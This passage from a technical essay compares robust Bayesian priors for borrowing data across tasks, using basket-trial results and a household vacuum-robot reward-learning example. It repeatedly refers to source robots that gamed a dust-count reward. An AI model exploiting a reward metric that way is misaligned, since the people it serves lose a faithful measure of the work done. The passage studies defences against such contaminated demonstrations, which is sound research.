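For the group of seven, the exchangeable–nonexchangeable model increases power by 20 percentage points when the other groups are a good guide and increases the false positive rate by 20 points when they are not. The modified version with the looser cut-off increases each by 10 points. The plain hierarchical model has a worse trade-off, increasing power by 27 points and the false positive rate by 43.

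The modified version excludes a group from sharing if its response rate differs from every other group's by more than the cut-off. It then sets each remaining group's probability of sharing based on how similar its results are to the others'. With a cut-off of zero, a group can share only if its observed rate exactly matches another group's. Groups of different sizes often can't match exactly, so the method stops sharing and loses nearly all its benefit for the group of seven. A fixed cut-off also doesn't account for noise, which can make a small group look different by chance.

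Schmitt and Baumann divided 100 patients among five groups in three ways. They tuned each method that had adjustable settings to maximize correct decisions. In one arrangement, the groups had 10, 10, 25, 25 and 30 patients. When the drug worked only in the three larger groups, a power prior based on similarity alone gave about 32% false positives in the two small groups. Adding the cap on large sources cut this to 17%, and the adaptive version, which has nothing to tune, gave 16%. When the drug worked in every group, power in the small groups was about 89% without the cap and 84% with either capped version.

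The cap protects small groups but not large ones. When the drug worked only in the smaller groups, the false positive rate in the group of 30 was 8% for the uncapped power prior and 12% to 13% for the capped ones. Averaged over six response patterns, the power prior with both the cap and tuning made the most correct decisions, 4.23 out of five, but the lowest score was 4.11. Schmitt and Baumann also chose each method's settings on the same simulated data they used to compare the methods.

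The exchangeable–nonexchangeable and plain hierarchical models had almost identical error rates in this comparison, although they differed greatly in the one by Daniells and colleagues. Much of this similarity arose because tuning set the sharing component's probability to 80% or 90% and used the same prior for the between-group variance in both models. So adding a mixture to a model doesn't guarantee much protection if the engineer tunes it mainly for cases where sharing works.

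A task can also resemble others in one respect and differ in another. In *Robust Bayesian hierarchical models for basket trials*, Cao, Mozgunov and Zheng (2025) consider trials that measure both a drug's benefits and its side effects. Their most flexible model has four components, which let a group share information about both outcomes, only one, or neither. They simulated trials with six groups of 12 to 24 patients, half of whom received the drug.

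In one scenario, the drug's effect on safety was the same in every group, but its benefit varied greatly. The plain hierarchical model's false positives rose steeply in the two groups with the most extreme benefits, while the four-component model's error rates stayed low. The four-component model also had about 5% more power than a model with separate mixtures for the two outcomes when the effects varied widely and were strongly correlated.

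A reward prior could use the same idea. A gamed home's data might be misleading about dust but accurate about how much people dislike noise at night, so the target could borrow the noise weight without the dust weight. But the number of components doubles with each weight, so a reward with ten weights would need 1,024.

### Clustering and weighting demonstrations

Instead of choosing between one shared prior and none, a system can sort tasks into clusters and share only within each cluster. Choi and Kim (2012) do this for rewards in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*. Their method infers a reward for each cluster of demonstrations, and it doesn't need to know the number of clusters in advance. It uses a *Dirichlet process*, under which the probabilities for a new demonstration $\xi$ are

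$$P(\text{join cluster } c) \propto n_c\,P(\xi \mid r_c), \qquad P(\text{start a new cluster}) \propto \alpha \int P(\xi \mid r)\,p(r)\,dr$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of demonstrations already in cluster $c$, $r_c$ is that cluster's reward, and $\alpha$ controls how readily new clusters form. A demonstration is more likely to join a cluster if the cluster's reward explains the behaviour well or if the cluster is already large.

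Favoring large clusters is a problem when many homes share an exploit. Suppose each home in version (c) counts as one item, the three gamed homes form a cluster, and $\alpha$ is 1. With $N(0,10^2)$ as the prior for a new cluster, the target's estimate is 1.8 if its standard error is 1 and 3.5 if its standard error is 2. Both estimates are worse than those from the even mixture, and adding more gamed homes would raise them further. Clusters can still help an engineer decide what to inspect. If one cluster contains only robots of the same model, its reward may reflect the robot more than the households.

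Other methods select relevant sources without forming clusters. Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee (2020), in *Bayesian Experience Reuse for Learning from Multiple Demonstrators*, train an agent on a new task while it also learns from demonstrators whose goals may conflict. The demonstrations include the rewards received, and the method estimates each task's reward as a weighted sum of shared features. It then chooses how often to use each source by minimising

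$$\Big\lVert \mu_{\text{target}} - \sum_i a_i\mu_i \Big\rVert^2 + \sum_i a_i^2 S_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i a_i = 1$$

where $\mu_i$ is the mean estimate of source $i$'s reward weights, $S_i$ measures the uncertainty of that estimate, and $a_i$ is the share of source training that uses its demonstrations. As training continues, the agent uses the sources less and its own experience more.

In version (a), this rule gives the gamed home a share of only 1%. But the target's own uncertainty doesn't affect the minimisation because it doesn't depend on the shares. If noise raised the target's observed value from 1 to 2, well within its margin of error, the gamed home's share would rise to about a fifth. In version (c), the shares must still add up to one, so the method gives the whole share to the gamed home with a weight of 3.9.

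The agent can recover from a bad choice of sources if it observes true rewards in the target task. But if the target robot is scored on the same dust total that robots exploited in the gamed homes, demonstrations from those homes will appear relevant, just as gamed data can appear relevant under PROMPT.

In later work, Tran and colleagues give each agent a weighted combination of common patterns instead of assigning it to one cluster. In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues fit several reward models to groups of people with different preferences, then train a language model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. This protects minorities with different tastes, but if one group's preferences were gamed, training could focus most on the faulty reward.

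### Do robust priors give up too much?

Sharing is most valuable for tasks with little data, but a robust prior also has the least evidence there for deciding whether to share. It may therefore either share too little to be useful or let errors through. Results from the group of seven patients support this concern, because no method increased power much there without a similar or larger rise in false positives.

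However, that comparison gives equal weight to a case where all the other groups mislead and a case where none do. Daniells and colleagues also ran 20,000 simulated trials in which each of five groups of 13 patients had a random true response rate, either below 15% or between 35% and 50%. On average, the exchangeable–nonexchangeable model kept three-quarters of the hierarchical model's gain in power over separate analysis, with a third of the added false positives. It reached the right conclusion for all five groups in 63.6% of trials, compared with 63.1% for the hierarchical model and 57.6% for separate analysis.

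The vacuum example allows a similar comparison for shared exploits. The table gives the target's mean squared error over many possible sets of demonstrations, with a standard error of 1.

| Method | Three honest sources | (c) Three gamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Target data alone | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary pooling | 0.06 | 8.94 |
| Limited translation, $D=1$ | 0.17 | 1.9 |
| Even mixture on the target | 0.22 | 2.1 |
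| Adaptive power prior | 0.19 | 2.1 |

All three robust methods keep more than four-fifths of the benefit of honest sources and prevent most of the harm from gamed ones. They still cause negative transfer in version (c), where their error is about twice what it would be if the sources were ignored. The mixture's estimate of 1.3 was for an observed value of exactly 1.0. When noise raises that value, the conflict shrinks and the estimate can rise quickly.

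The best method depends on how likely the sources are to share an exploit. If these two cases were the only possibilities, ordinary pooling would have a lower expected error than the mixture only if the chance of version (c) were below about 2%. Ignoring the sources would beat the mixture only if that chance were above about 40%. An engineer who isn't nearly certain that the sources share no exploit therefore has good reason to protect against one, although smaller errors or noisier target data would change these figures.

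A mixture also retains disagreement between possible weights, which an average hides. When the target's standard error is 2, the estimate of 2.9 makes the robot clean twice, although the full posterior gives a 62% probability to a weight near 4 and a 38% probability to an independent estimate centred near 1. A robot that used both possibilities, which is the aim of Multitask Inverse Reward Design, could ask the household whether a second pass is worth the noise. One clear answer could correct the estimate more than further tuning of the prior would.
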